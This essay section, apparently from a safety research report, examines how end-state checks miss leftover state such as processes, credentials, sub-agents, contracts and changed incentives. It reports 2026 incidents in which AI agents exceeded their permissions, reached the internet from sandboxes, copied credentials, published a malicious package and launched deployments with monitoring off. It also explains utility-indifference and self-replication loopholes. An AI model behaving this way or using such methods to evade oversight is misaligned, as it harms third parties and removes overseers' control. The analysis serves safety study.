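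According to Arbital, we should expect this pattern when three conditions hold. First, the system is searching for anything that meets some criterion, so blocking one route leaves others. Second, the domain is too rich for people to be sure they have described all the relevant plans similar to a forbidden one. Third, nobody can specify exactly what they want in that domain.

Patching can end if one of these is no longer true. In noughts and crosses, people can forbid the centre square and then check every other square to confirm that none plays the same role. The company could similarly limit the AI to a short list of commands that read, write and compare records but cannot start a program, create a schedule or contact an outside service. Engineers could then examine everything the commands make possible. Arbital recommends lists of approved actions like this one over ever-longer lists of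 prohibitions.

Patching also ends if people can state exactly what they want. A chess program may find unexpected moves, but its programmers don't have to keep patching the definition of winning, because the rules already identify every winning position. The equivalent for a terminal condition is a sound check, which passes a reachable state only if it is safe to leave alone.

A search for the cheapest plan may also stop producing leftovers while the check is still unsound. Suppose the copying program costs £120, the scheduled job £130 and the outside service £180. The cheapest clean plan costs £200, and every other harmful plan costs at least £230. Once the company has prohibited the first three, the clean plan is the cheapest one left, even though other harmful plans could still pass the check. But this result depends on what the AI knows how to do. If a more capable version finds a harmful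 plan for £150, the company needs a fourth prohibition. In Arbital's story, the AI goes back to helping people take out the garbage after the last patch, and all seems well until it becomes capable enough to think of something new.

### Goals that an AI can fully satisfy

One objection is that a system has no reason to keep optimising once it has fully satisfied its goal. This is partly right, because a pass-or-fail condition gives no extra credit for flooding the building instead of just filling the cauldron, which is why the omitted-attributes theorem does not apply directly.

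As the cauldron example showed, though, a system with a pass-or-fail goal can still keep increasing its probability of passing. The designers could remove that incentive too, by accepting any plan whose probability of passing is at least 0.999. Yudkowsky answers that flooding the room also meets this threshold, so something else has to decide between flooding it and adding four buckets. If even one stage of the system ranks the options, it may favour an extreme one. His example is a component that suggests plans while trying to minimise its own use of disk space. A system that accepts any plan meeting the threshold might also create a sub-agent that maximises, because doing so is one way to meet it.

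A system that has to prove its plans safe may contain a stage of this kind even if nobody asks for the plan that uses the fewest resources. It has to find a plan that the verifier can check, and some plans are easier to prove correct than others. A program that keeps copying until after six might need a simpler proof than a careful handover, because fewer things can go wrong before the deadline. If so, the search for a proof would favour the program that keeps copying.

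Pass-or-fail scoring should help most when clean plans pass easily. A comment on *When to use quantilization* makes this point about teachers whose pay depends only on whether their students' test scores reach a threshold. Good teachers who care somewhat about real learning can usually reach it without teaching to the test, but weaker teachers still have a reason to game it. Similarly, if few orders arrive overnight, a clean migration might easily reach 0.999, and even a slight preference for tidy plans would select it. On a busy night, the copying program might be the only easy way to reach the threshold.

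### Choosing plans less aggressively

Searching less hard also reduces the risk. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* suggests choosing at random among the acceptable options, or taking the first acceptable one. In the table, this keeps the chance of a harmful plan at 1 per cent, whatever the plans cost. But the company gives up the benefits of comparing plans, and the method works only if most acceptable plans are harmless.

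Jessica Taylor's quantilisation is a compromise between choosing an action at random and choosing the best one. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work there, gives the example of an AI that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution, such as the actions people take when doing the same job. It ranks these actions by score and chooses at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the highest-scoring action. If q is 0.1, it chooses from the top 10 per cent.

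A quantiliser selects any plan at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If 1 per cent of the base plans are harmful and q is 0.1, the chance of choosing a harmful plan is at most 10 per cent. The chance reaches that limit when every harmful plan ranks above the clean ones, because harmful plans then make up a tenth of the top tenth, from which the quantiliser chooses. That is much lower than the 99.3 per cent chance from taking the top-ranked of 500 plans, but still ten times the chance from choosing at random. With q at 0.01, the limit is 100 per cent and offers no protection.

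*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains when Taylor's guarantee about expected losses holds. If hidden effects can only be neutral or bad and the base actions have an average hidden loss of at most k, the quantiliser's average hidden loss is at most k/q. The guarantee fails if hidden effects can also be good without limit. Large benefits might then offset large harms in the base distribution, and the quantiliser could keep the harmful actions while discarding the beneficial ones. In that case, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* suggests that allowing for unlimited hidden benefits is the right assumption for fully general, autonomous tasks, because actions can have complex effects long afterwards.

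Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated games where the score differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and leaving it to bounce indefinitely. Agents trained to maximise the score exploited such tricks in all three games, and the quantilisers did better than these agents by the designer's standard. But compared with simple imitation of human players, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 was substantially better in only one game, and the quantilisers were somewhat worse in the other two. So the experiments support limiting optimisation more strongly than they support quantilisation in particular.

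The quality of the base distribution matters especially for leftover state, because engineers also forget to turn things off, and a quantiliser that learns from them can make this mistake up to 1/q times as often as they do. Its advantage over an unrestricted search is that it would not produce a kind of leftover that never appears in the base distribution. Cross and colleagues also see quantilisers as a promising way to limit the pressure towards extreme outcomes.

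### Whether the argument applies to real systems

A commenter on Arbital's article agrees that systems built to maximise a goal while avoiding a list of forbidden methods would be unworkable, but thinks reasonable developers mostly won't try to build them. The article's author suggests they may really disagree about whether advanced AI systems will maximise anything over a large, varied set of options. Proposals for verified plans depend on a search for plans that meet a formal specification, so rejecting explicit goals isn't enough to avoid the problem.

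Present language models may be less prone to edge instantiation than the planners in these arguments. They learn from human writing, so their first plan is often one a person might have suggested, which gives some of the protection of quantilisation. There are exceptions. In one informal report, a Claude model asked to collect wood in Minecraft dismantled a player's house. Benchmarks can measure how often present agents make such mistakes, but a low rate for single plans wouldn't show that choosing among many plans is safe. If only 1 per cent of a model's passing plans leave something harmful behind, a company that generates 500 of them and keeps the cheapest could still choose a harmful one almost every time.

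## Which processes, agents and resources can outlast a plan?

When an AI system stops at the end of its plan, other computers keep running, and they maintain most of what the plan can leave behind. An operating system keeps a program running, a cloud company hosts a second AI agent, a website continues to accept a password, and a bank holds a balance. Whoever maintains a leftover therefore usually has the best record of it, but an end-state check normally examines the plan's intended result instead.

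### Running and scheduled processes

A process is a running program. When one program starts another, the operating system gives the new process its own memory and identification number. On Unix-like systems, which run most servers, the new process doesn't automatically end when the program that started it does. The operating system assigns it a new parent, and it keeps running. The copying program in the database example can therefore keep running after the AI that started it has stopped.

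A list of running processes would show the copying program but miss a scheduled job between runs, when the job is only an entry in a table. It would also miss cloud service triggers, which run a program whenever some event occurs, such as the arrival of a new file, and which might not fire for months.

A leftover process often becomes harmful when a fact its code relies on stops being true. The copying program relies on the old server having the correct version of every record, which was true until the clerk's correction at nine. Suppose the AI also creates a nightly job that empties a folder named "staging", where the AI keeps temporary files. The job is harmless at the horizon and for the next four months. Then another team gives its folder of scanned invoices the same name, and the job deletes the invoices that night.

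An engineer could learn more from a log of everything the AI created than from a list of what is running when the plan ends. If the log covers every process, schedule and trigger, the engineer can cross off those that have ended or been removed by the AI, and whatever is left still exists. For example, if the AI started 4,212 processes and 4,211 have ended, one is still running. Operating systems and cloud providers can keep such logs, but some are off by default, and each log covers only its owner's machines.

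### Access rights and credentials

An access right is an entry in a service's records that lets a person or program do something there. They prove they have that right with a credential, such as a password or a digital key. To move the customer records, the AI might create an account on the new database with permission to change anything. The tables look the same at six whether or not this account still exists. Asking staff to log in wouldn't reveal it either, because an extra account doesn't stop the others from working.

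An unused account does nothing by itself. It becomes dangerous if the wrong person gets the password, or if the information it can reach becomes more sensitive. If a company adds payment details a year later to a database the account can read, anyone with the forgotten password can read those too.

The database's list of accounts would reveal the extra one, but copies of credentials are harder to find. A service can list the keys it has issued but not the number of copies of each, because copying a key changes nothing at the service. If the AI saved a key in a file or sent it to another system, the service would have no sign of this until someone used the copy, and even then the use might look normal. No inspection can prove that there are no copies, but the engineer doesn't have to find them, because cancelling the key and issuing a new one makes every copy useless.

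In an account of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, after another lab's agent had left the token publicly accessible. The other agent may still have been running, so this may not be a case of state outlasting a run. The risk exists either way, because the token would have worked for anyone who found it until someone cancelled it. GPT-5.6 Sol also registered accounts with outside internet services during these tests, and such accounts normally stay open until someone closes them.

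### Money, computing capacity and data

Suppose the AI pays £500 into a prepaid account with a cloud provider, spends £80 on the migration and leaves £420. The money is harmless on its own, but if a scheduled copying job draws £2 a day from the same account, the balance will keep the job running for 210 days. An engineer may therefore need to know about leftover money to predict how long a leftover process will last.

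Rented computing capacity costs money until someone cancels it. A server at £3 an hour costs £2,160 over 30 days, and anyone with its password can use it during that time. A check that compares customer records would miss both the server and the charges. The provider's billing records would show both, but a monthly invoice may arrive weeks after the plan ends, and a prepaid account may not produce an invoice at all.

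Data is cheap to keep, and anyone who can read it can copy it. A careful AI, like a careful engineer, would back up the customer records before moving them, and it might leave the backup with an outside storage provider. The backup is useful at six because something might still go wrong with the new database. It becomes a problem if someone accidentally makes the storage public, or if a customer asks the company to delete their details and the staff delete them only from the database. Searching the company's own disks wouldn't find the backup, so the most useful record is a log of where the AI sent data.

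Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes a case OpenAI disclosed, in which an unreleased model had to find the IDs and names of lakes larger than five million square metres. The model found the correct answer, but when asked for a citation, it uploaded a file to the internet without the user's knowledge so that it could cite the file. A check that compared the answer with the correct list of lakes would have passed, and the file would have stayed online.

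According to InfoCity's *OpenAI приостановила обучение новых ИИ-моделей* (2026), OpenAI's agents put 53 private images belonging to ChatGPT users on the internet. By September most of these were gone, and OpenAI was negotiating with hosting companies to remove the rest. Until its report on a run of 20 September, OpenAI had disclosed no unauthorised activity after 20 July (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). The remaining images had therefore probably been online for about two months, outlasting the runs that published them. Deleting an image from its host also doesn't remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

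Stored text can also affect later AI systems. Financial Express also lists an unreleased OpenAI research model that inserted unrelated instructions into its task summaries, and OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries. If another run starts from one of these summaries, it may follow the instruction long after the original run has ended. An engineer could find the instruction only by reading the summary, which looks like a routine record rather than something that could cause an action.

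### Why sub-agents are the hardest to deal with

A sub-agent can involve all of these leftovers, because it runs as a process, uses credentials, spends money and stores data. Unlike the copying program, which repeats the same action every minute, it also chooses its actions to pursue a goal, using whatever information it receives.

Suppose the AI rents a server from another company and starts a second agent there, with instructions to keep the customer records consistent and fix any problems. At six the records match, so the sub-agent has nothing to do. When the clerk corrects the address at nine, the sub-agent changes it back, just as the copying program would. The sub-agent might also respond to later obstacles, even if the first AI didn't plan for them. If the company then switches off the old server, the copying program fails with an error, but the sub-agent might find a backup and restore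 the old address. If the clerk emails to complain, it might reply with a persuasive explanation. If its prepaid account runs low, it might ask the finance department for more money.

A sub-agent's future behaviour is therefore much harder to predict than the copying program's. An engineer who finds the copying program can read its code and work out what it will do with any pair of records. Reading a sub-agent's instructions isn't enough, because its behaviour also depends on a language model, whose response to a new situation may surprise even its developers. Watching a sub-agent for a while also helps less than watching the hidden quantity in the earlier example. That quantity changed by the same factor every day, so a few readings could show whether it would grow or fade. A sub-agent's behaviour can change as soon as it receives new information, so a harmless week is weaker evidence that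 the next week will be harmless.

Shutting down an agent may not stop the sub-agents it created. Some tools for running groups of agents end the sub-agents along with the main agent, because they all belong to one session. This doesn't work if the agent has launched a separate system on another machine or under another account. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI has seen several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off, so the company was monitoring only the original agent.

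A complete log of the first AI's commands would show that it had started a sub-agent, but not what the sub-agent then started. To trace that, an engineer would need logs from every machine that a sub-agent had used, and some of those machines might belong to companies with no reason to share their records. If a sub-agent relies on a commercial language model, the company that sells access to the model also has a record of each request and the account that paid for it.

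### Requiring new agents to obey the off switch

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues described this problem in the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, long before companies began using language models as agents. They ask how to design an AI that lets its programmers correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds new systems. A corrigible AI should therefore create other agents only if they are corrigible too. In the formal version of the problem, the AI has a shutdown button, and its goals should give it a reason to build sub-agents only insofar as they also obey the button.

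One idea the paper examines is utility indifference, which comes from Stuart Armstrong and aims to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. The AI has a normal goal, U_N, and a shutdown goal, U_S. It takes an action a, after which someone either presses the button or doesn't, and then it acts again. Without a press, its score is U_N. After a press, its score is U_S plus a correction:

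f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here E is the expected value. The correction makes the expected score after a button press equal to the expected score without one, so the AI gains nothing by preventing or causing a press. But the correction also makes the AI choose its first action as if nobody would ever press the button.

Suppose an obedient sub-agent takes more work to build than a disobedient one, which ignores the button. The AI's expected normal score is 95 if it builds the obedient sub-agent and 100 if it builds the disobedient one. After a press, the shutdown score is 10 if the sub-agent stops and 0 if it keeps going. The correction is then 85 for the obedient sub-agent and 100 for the disobedient one, so the totals after a press are 95 and 100. The AI therefore builds the disobedient sub-agent, because the correction cancels the penalty that the shutdown goal gives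 a sub-agent for continuing.

Soares and colleagues could not show that any proposal they examined met all their requirements, and they left the problem open. The problem affects time limits as well as shutdown buttons. Dalrymple's reward turns negative unless the agent has shut down in time, so the agent has no motive to keep working after the deadline. But it may still start a sub-agent to raise its chance of success before the deadline, and it loses nothing if the sub-agent then continues. To close this loophole, the designers would have to define shutdown to include everything the agent had started. Penalties for an AI's own side effects can have a similar loophole.

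That definition would have to say what counts as a sub-agent. For example, a scheduled job might send the day's customer complaints to a language model every night and carry out whatever the model recommends. One engineer might call this a scheduled job and another an agent. A rule that applied only to systems with "agent" in their description would miss it, and a search for plans that need few resources could easily produce one that uses such a job.

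### How well AI systems can copy themselves

A sub-agent would be especially hard to stop if it ran on its own copy of an AI model, because no model provider could then cut off its access. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of tests of the abilities a model would need to replicate itself. The tests cover obtaining the weights, acquiring money and computing capacity, installing a copy on new machines and keeping it running there.

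The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups of tests, and in 9 when only the hardest version of each counted. Models could rent servers from cloud companies, for example, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

A model gets credit in these scores if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, a score of 50 per cent means each one succeeds only about 7 per cent of the time. That is reassuring if a failed attempt would alert somebody, but less so if the model can keep trying unnoticed. The institute also tested the abilities separately. A system that succeeds 60 per cent of the time at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time, although it could do better by retrying the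 steps that failed.

Success on the institute's self-replication tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The institute judged that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the failures of 2025 are weak evidence of what the best models would fail at now. The tests also use simplified versions of real services. The institute tells the model to attempt the task, so the tests measure ability and not how likely a model is to try.

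An AI can leave a sub-agent running without copying itself, so an end-state check that looks only for self-replication can miss it. The sub-agent can be a short program on a rented server that sends requests to a commercial language model, which requires a payment method and an API key but no copy of any weights. The model provider can stop the sub-agent by cancelling the key, but only after someone notices it.

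### What remained after the incidents of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems without permission during tests and training. These cases are useful because the companies have published some details of what remained or had spread, who found it and how long that took. None of the cases involved a formally verified terminal condition, so they don't show how often one would fail.

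Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases that the company found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The test instructions had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access, and 15 real systems ran the package during the hour or so that the package was online. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude collected and then used to reach more of its systems. PyPI's automatic defences removed the package, which stopped new downloads but could not reverse what had happened on the 15 systems or cancel the copied credentials.

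Anthropic doesn't say whether the run was over when PyPI removed the package, so the package may not have outlasted it. There is better evidence that credentials outlasted a run. Claude models copied credentials in at least two of the three incidents, each of which affected a different organisation. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and notified the organisations four days later. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. At least one of these two must have had its credentials copied, and it had no warning to cancel them until after the run had ended. Those credentials may well have kept working until then.

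Anthropic's earliest incidents date to April, so some of the activity went unnoticed for roughly three months. Anthropic started its review after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and it identified all three cases within a day. The evidence was already in its transcripts, but nobody had searched them for such incidents.

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website is mainly a case of late detection. On 18 June, an internal model researching spending on medicines gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on the country's national health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline drawn from documents tabled in parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 84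 days after the access (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The agency took the site offline on 15 September.

The model may also have left something behind. OpenAI's email said that the model had created "a small test file on the server" and read it back. The passages that Information Age quotes don't mention anyone deleting the file, so it could have been there for months, but this isn't established. The email also reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials or set up ongoing access, and officials gave the minister the same assurance on 18 September. Although OpenAI had its own records of the run, its later statement, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI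 promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), contradicts the email about credentials. It says that the model retrieved internal files and credentials and wrote files on the system.

A grader who saw only the model's answer about medicine spending would have learned none of this. More cases may emerge, because OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

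In the training run of 20 September, an OpenAI agent that should have had no internet access began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Doan, in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*, reports at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, an alert followed about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

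This case is relevant to any plan with a time limit. A proof that covers an AI's actions until six assumes that the AI will stop at six, and OpenAI's automatic stop didn't work even though the monitoring did. Nothing in these accounts shows that the agent left anything running afterwards, so this isn't an example of state that outlasted a run.

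## How do contracts and changed incentives escape an end-state check?

An AI system that stops on time can still leave its owner with agreements to honour. Suppose the company in the database example rents its old server, and the lease ends at midnight. The AI needs the server until six, so it accepts the only extension the hosting provider offers, with a minimum term of 24 months at £900 a month. At six the tables match, and the company's bank balance is the same as the evening before, because the first invoice won't arrive until the end of the month. But the company now has to pay £21,600 over the next two years.

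Unlike the copying program, a contract can persist without a computer. It lasts because the provider expects the company to pay and can go to court if it doesn't. The only evidence may be an entry in the provider's order system, so an engineer could search every machine the company owns without finding any record of the contract.

### Promises that cost nothing at the horizon

A debt can even improve a reading. Suppose a terminal condition requires at least £100,000 in the bank and the company has £60,000. If the AI borrows £50,000 on the last afternoon, the balance rises to £110,000 and the check passes, although the company is no richer. The company's accounts should show the loan, but they will omit it if the accountants don't know about it.

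Other promises cost nothing unless something happens later. Suppose the AI gets a discount from a computer supplier by giving the supplier an option to sell the company 100 servers at £2,000 each at any time in the next year. While the market price is £2,000 or more, the supplier has no reason to use the option. If the price falls to £1,200, the supplier can make the company pay £80,000 more than the servers are worth. A guarantee of another firm's loan also costs nothing unless that firm fails to repay. An engineer who found either promise would still have to estimate how likely it was to cost money, and how much.

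### Can the company refuse to pay?

The company might argue that no employee ever agreed to the lease, but in most of the United States that argument alone would fail. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a note by the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute. The act applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. Under *Section 14*, the Massachusetts Legislature's version of the act's rule on automated transactions, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

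The Act lets a person who makes an error while dealing with a machine cancel the deal if, among other conditions, the machine gave them no chance to correct the error and they report it promptly. When the machine makes the error, the Act mostly leaves the matter to the ordinary law of mistake.

The United Nations' commission on international trade law published a newer text on the same subject, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), as a template for national laws. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the automated system did. Article 6 gives the same protection to contracts written in computer code.

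Article 7 attributes an action to the person who uses the system to take it, even if the outcome was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attribution. UNCITRAL's guide adds that this person needn't know about the individual steps the system took. Other rules determine who owes what, but attribution prevents the company from treating the AI as a separate party that made its own agreement.

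Under Article 8, which is optional for countries that adopt the text, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the AI had accepted a rent of £900,000 a month for one server, the provider should have realised that something was wrong. But a two-year lease at £900 a month looks like any other order, so the company would probably have to pay. The rule therefore helps mainly with absurd contracts, but an AI looking for an easy way to finish its task is more likely to agree to an ordinary-looking one.

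Article 9 preserves any duty under other laws to disclose information about automated systems, such as their operation logs, but does not create one. A contract can therefore be valid under the Model Law even if the company has no list of what its AI agreed to.

A model law has no force until a country enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended the model law on automated contracting to all states in December 2024. UNCITRAL's overview of which states have adopted its texts has no column for automated contracting in the 1 September edition (UNCITRAL, 2026). Some state may still have used the text, but the model law's practical influence is still unclear.

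### Programs that no one can cancel

Some promises can be carried out without a court or a willing counterparty. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program stored on one. According to *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide from the Ethereum blockchain's website, such a program can hold a balance and runs as written, without a user controlling it. By default, nobody can delete it. Someone must send a transaction to trigger it, but somebody probably will if the program pays them for it.

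Whether people can change the program later depends on how its creators set it up. Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) quotes a court's distinction between mutable contracts, which a person or group manages, and immutable ones, which nobody can alter or remove. Managers can make a mutable contract immutable but can't reverse that step. An AI could therefore create a program that people can still stop on Monday, then make it immutable on Tuesday, just before the horizon.

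The case concerned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many users' cryptocurrency to make payments harder to trace. In November 2024 a US appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning it, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. The court reasoned that nobody could control Tornado Cash's immutable programs or exclude others from using them, so they were not property that the Treasury could block. It also held that such a program is neither a contract nor a service, according to BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful*.

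The ruling interprets sanctions law, so it doesn't decide what happens in a dispute over a debt. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many organisations running decentralised networks keep some control over them, and the court's reasoning doesn't seem to cover those networks. Ethereum's ledger is public, so an engineer who knows the program's address can read its code, which may make the program easier to find than the server lease. But the case shows that finding such a program may not help much if nobody can cancel it.

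### A rival that changes its mind

A plan can also change the incentives of other people and firms without leaving any contract or program behind. Those incentives depend on what they expect to gain from each choice, and their expectations can change while everything an engineer might measure stays the same.

Suppose two firms are developing similar medical pumps. One of them, the rival, expects to gain £3 million if it shows restraint and finishes its safety tests before selling any pumps. It expects to gain only £2 million if it races to market with the tests unfinished, so it intends to finish them.

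The other firm has an AI system negotiate with a large hospital group for a month. To keep the group interested, the AI suggests that it give all its business to whichever firm delivers first. The group's buyers like the idea and mention it to the rival. Nobody signs anything, but the rival now expects to gain 4 from racing. When the month ends, the firm checks that no money, stock, equipment or staff have moved except as planned. This table compares the outcome with what would have happened without the AI's suggestion:

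| | Without the suggestion | With the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's expected gain from restraint | 3 | 3 |
| Rival's expected gain from racing | 2 | 4 |
| Physical and financial reading at the horizon | No unplanned change | No unplanned change |
| What the rival does afterwards | Finishes its tests | Sells untested pumps |

In the earlier notation, the full state is (x, e), where x contains the physical and financial variables and e is the rival's expected gain from racing. The observation map keeps only x, so (x, 2) and (x, 4) give the same reading. The rival races when e is greater than 3. If untested pumps would do more harm than the bound allows, (x, 4) is unsafe and (x, 2) may be safe. As with the copying program, no rule based on the reading can distinguish them.

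The rival can change its plans without being certain that the hospital group will keep its word. Suppose racing brings 4 if the group keeps its word and 2 if it doesn't, and the rival thinks it will keep its word with probability p. The expected gain from racing is then 2 + 2p, which is greater than 3 when p is above one half. If a remark over lunch raises p from 0.45 to 0.55, the expected gain rises from 2.9 to 3.1 and the rival changes its plans.

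The belief can also be false. If the group later splits its order between the firms, the rival gains only 2 from racing and would have done better to wait, but by then patients may already be using the untested pumps.

A log of the AI's messages would contain the suggestion to the hospital group, but the engineer would need some idea of the rival's expected gains to see why the suggestion mattered. The same suggestion would have been harmless if it had raised the gain from racing to only 2.5.

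### Commitments that change what others do

The AI in this example may not have meant to affect the rival, but people do this sort of thing deliberately. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) analyses how you can sometimes influence other people by limiting your own future choices, if those people know about the limit. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy has to expect a fight and may decide not to attack.

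Contracts can have the same effect. Suppose an AI signs an agreement that commits its company to match any competitor's price or pay customers £1 million. Competitors may then have little reason to cut their prices, because doing so would win them few customers. The company never pays the £1 million, so an engineer who found the agreement might list it as an unlikely expense, even though its main effect would be to make customers everywhere pay more.

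A commitment usually leaves evidence with the people it influences, since they have to know about it. But firms that compete every day can learn to predict each other's reactions from past responses to price changes, without a letter or an announcement.

### High prices and price wars that never happen

Suppose two petrol stations are on the same road. Each earns £1,000 a day if both charge a high price and £600 if both charge a low one. A station that undercuts the other for a day earns £1,500, £500 more than usual. But if the other station responds with two days of low prices before both go back to high ones, the station that undercut first loses £400 on each of those days, or £800. If both stations expect this response, undercutting doesn't pay, so prices stay high and the price war never happens.

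Economists call this tacit collusion when the firms have made no agreement. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that quite simple programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a method that builds a table of the long-run profit each action is likely to bring. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) treats this result as the standard evidence from simulations, and notes that Calvano and colleagues attributed the high prices to rewards and punishments like those of the petrol stations.

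When a competitor's pricing software learns to punish price cuts, the threat of a price war is stored in the competitor's computer. Suppose an AI sets one fuel station's prices until the end of March, and a rival station's program learns to answer any cut with two days of low prices. The AI stops on time. In April the first station's manager tries a lower price, loses money and raises it again, so drivers keep paying the high price after the AI has gone.

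*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews several studies suggesting that pricing software can raise prices in real markets, though not always in this way. In German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did, which fits the idea that each program has to learn how the other will respond. But Brown and MacKay (2023) found that prices rose for all sellers when only some of them had faster pricing technology. Musolff (2022) found patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Theory and laboratory experiments also suggest that collusion is harder to sustain with more firms. These results concern firms that were still competing, so they don't show how long high prices would last if one firm's software stopped.

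In more recent experiments, Fish and colleagues had language models set prices. The models followed a written prompt and kept written plans. The researchers examined whether the models reasoned about price wars and responded to competitors' past prices as a punishment strategy would. With written plans, an expectation could persist in a note such as "don't cut prices again", which a later model might read and follow.

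*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a similar test. Two GPT-4o agents sold competing products in three runs of 300 rounds, using a "collusive" prompt and a "competitive" one. They set prices based on the prompt and on earlier prices and profits. The researchers compared the outcomes with the competitive equilibrium of a single round, in which neither seller could earn more by changing only its own price, and with what a monopolist owning both products would do. In the petrol example, these benchmarks might be £600 and £1,000 a day, so a station earning £900 would be three quarters of the way from competition to monopoly.

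Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. At least one model kept its prices above the competitive benchmark in both markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models with lasting memory divided a market between them. Each firm came to specialise in certain products, although the models could not communicate directly. These results come from simulations, so they show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is among real businesses.

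The researchers could calculate a competitive price because they had written the demand equations themselves. Someone who sees only the prices in a real market can't do this. If petrol costs £1.80 a litre every day for a year, the stations may be colluding, or they may be competing in a town where fuel is expensive to deliver. A cut followed by two days of low prices looks more like a punishment, but a brief fall in the wholesale price could produce the same pattern.

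Data on costs and demand would help show whether the price is too high, but the threat that keeps it high may never appear in the data, because a threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out. An investigator could look for the threat in the competitor's software, or have one station lower its price and see what happens.

### Which changes should count?

Almost everything a company does changes what somebody else expects. A new café gives the café next door a reason to lower its prices or improve its coffee, and nobody would call that lasting effect dangerous. A terminal condition that prohibited every change in incentives would rule out every useful plan.

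This is a good argument against counting every change, but it doesn't show that ordinary changes are safe. Leases are ordinary too, and an accountant would still count the £21,600. Whether a state is unsafe depends on the harm that follows from it, and the rival's untested pumps could hurt just as many people whether or not its change of mind was usual.

Latent state must already exist at the horizon. The rival's expectation existed when the month ended, so it was latent state. If the hospital group had come up with the idea by itself a month later, that would have been a new event. A letter already in the post at the horizon is latent state even if the rival has not yet opened it.

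Deciding what to compare the outcome with is harder. If the firm had done nothing, the rival would have finished its tests, so the AI's plan seems to have caused the race. But a human negotiator might well have made the same suggestion, in which case using the AI made no difference. The right comparison depends on what people want to know. A company deciding whether AI is worse than its staff needs the comparison with a human negotiator, but someone deciding whether the world is safe to leave alone needs to know what the rival expects, whatever caused that expectation.

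Dalrymple and colleagues describe a related difficulty with safety specifications. Forbidding an AI from taking actions that could plausibly cause harm would require formal definitions of both harm and causation. Neither is easy to define in general, although there are theoretical proposals, and engineers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting.

A condition could instead count only changes caused by lies, threats or binding commitments. That would not flag the café case, and it matches many people's sense of fair competition. But it would also pass the plan for the medical pumps, because the AI's suggestion was honest and bound nobody.

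The check could also count only changes that a competent person could have foreseen, much like the Article 8 standard of what a user could reasonably have expected. This would keep the task manageable, and it seems fair for deciding who should pay. It is less suitable for checking a very capable AI, which might use reactions that no person would have predicted.

For safety, it seems best to count any expectation that exists at the horizon and could plausibly lead to more harm than the bound allows, however it arose. People then have to judge which reactions are plausible. They may miss the rival's decision to race if they consider too few, but counting every imaginable reaction could make even opening a café seem unsafe, because it might start a ruinous price war.

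## What do end-state checks on present AI agents miss?

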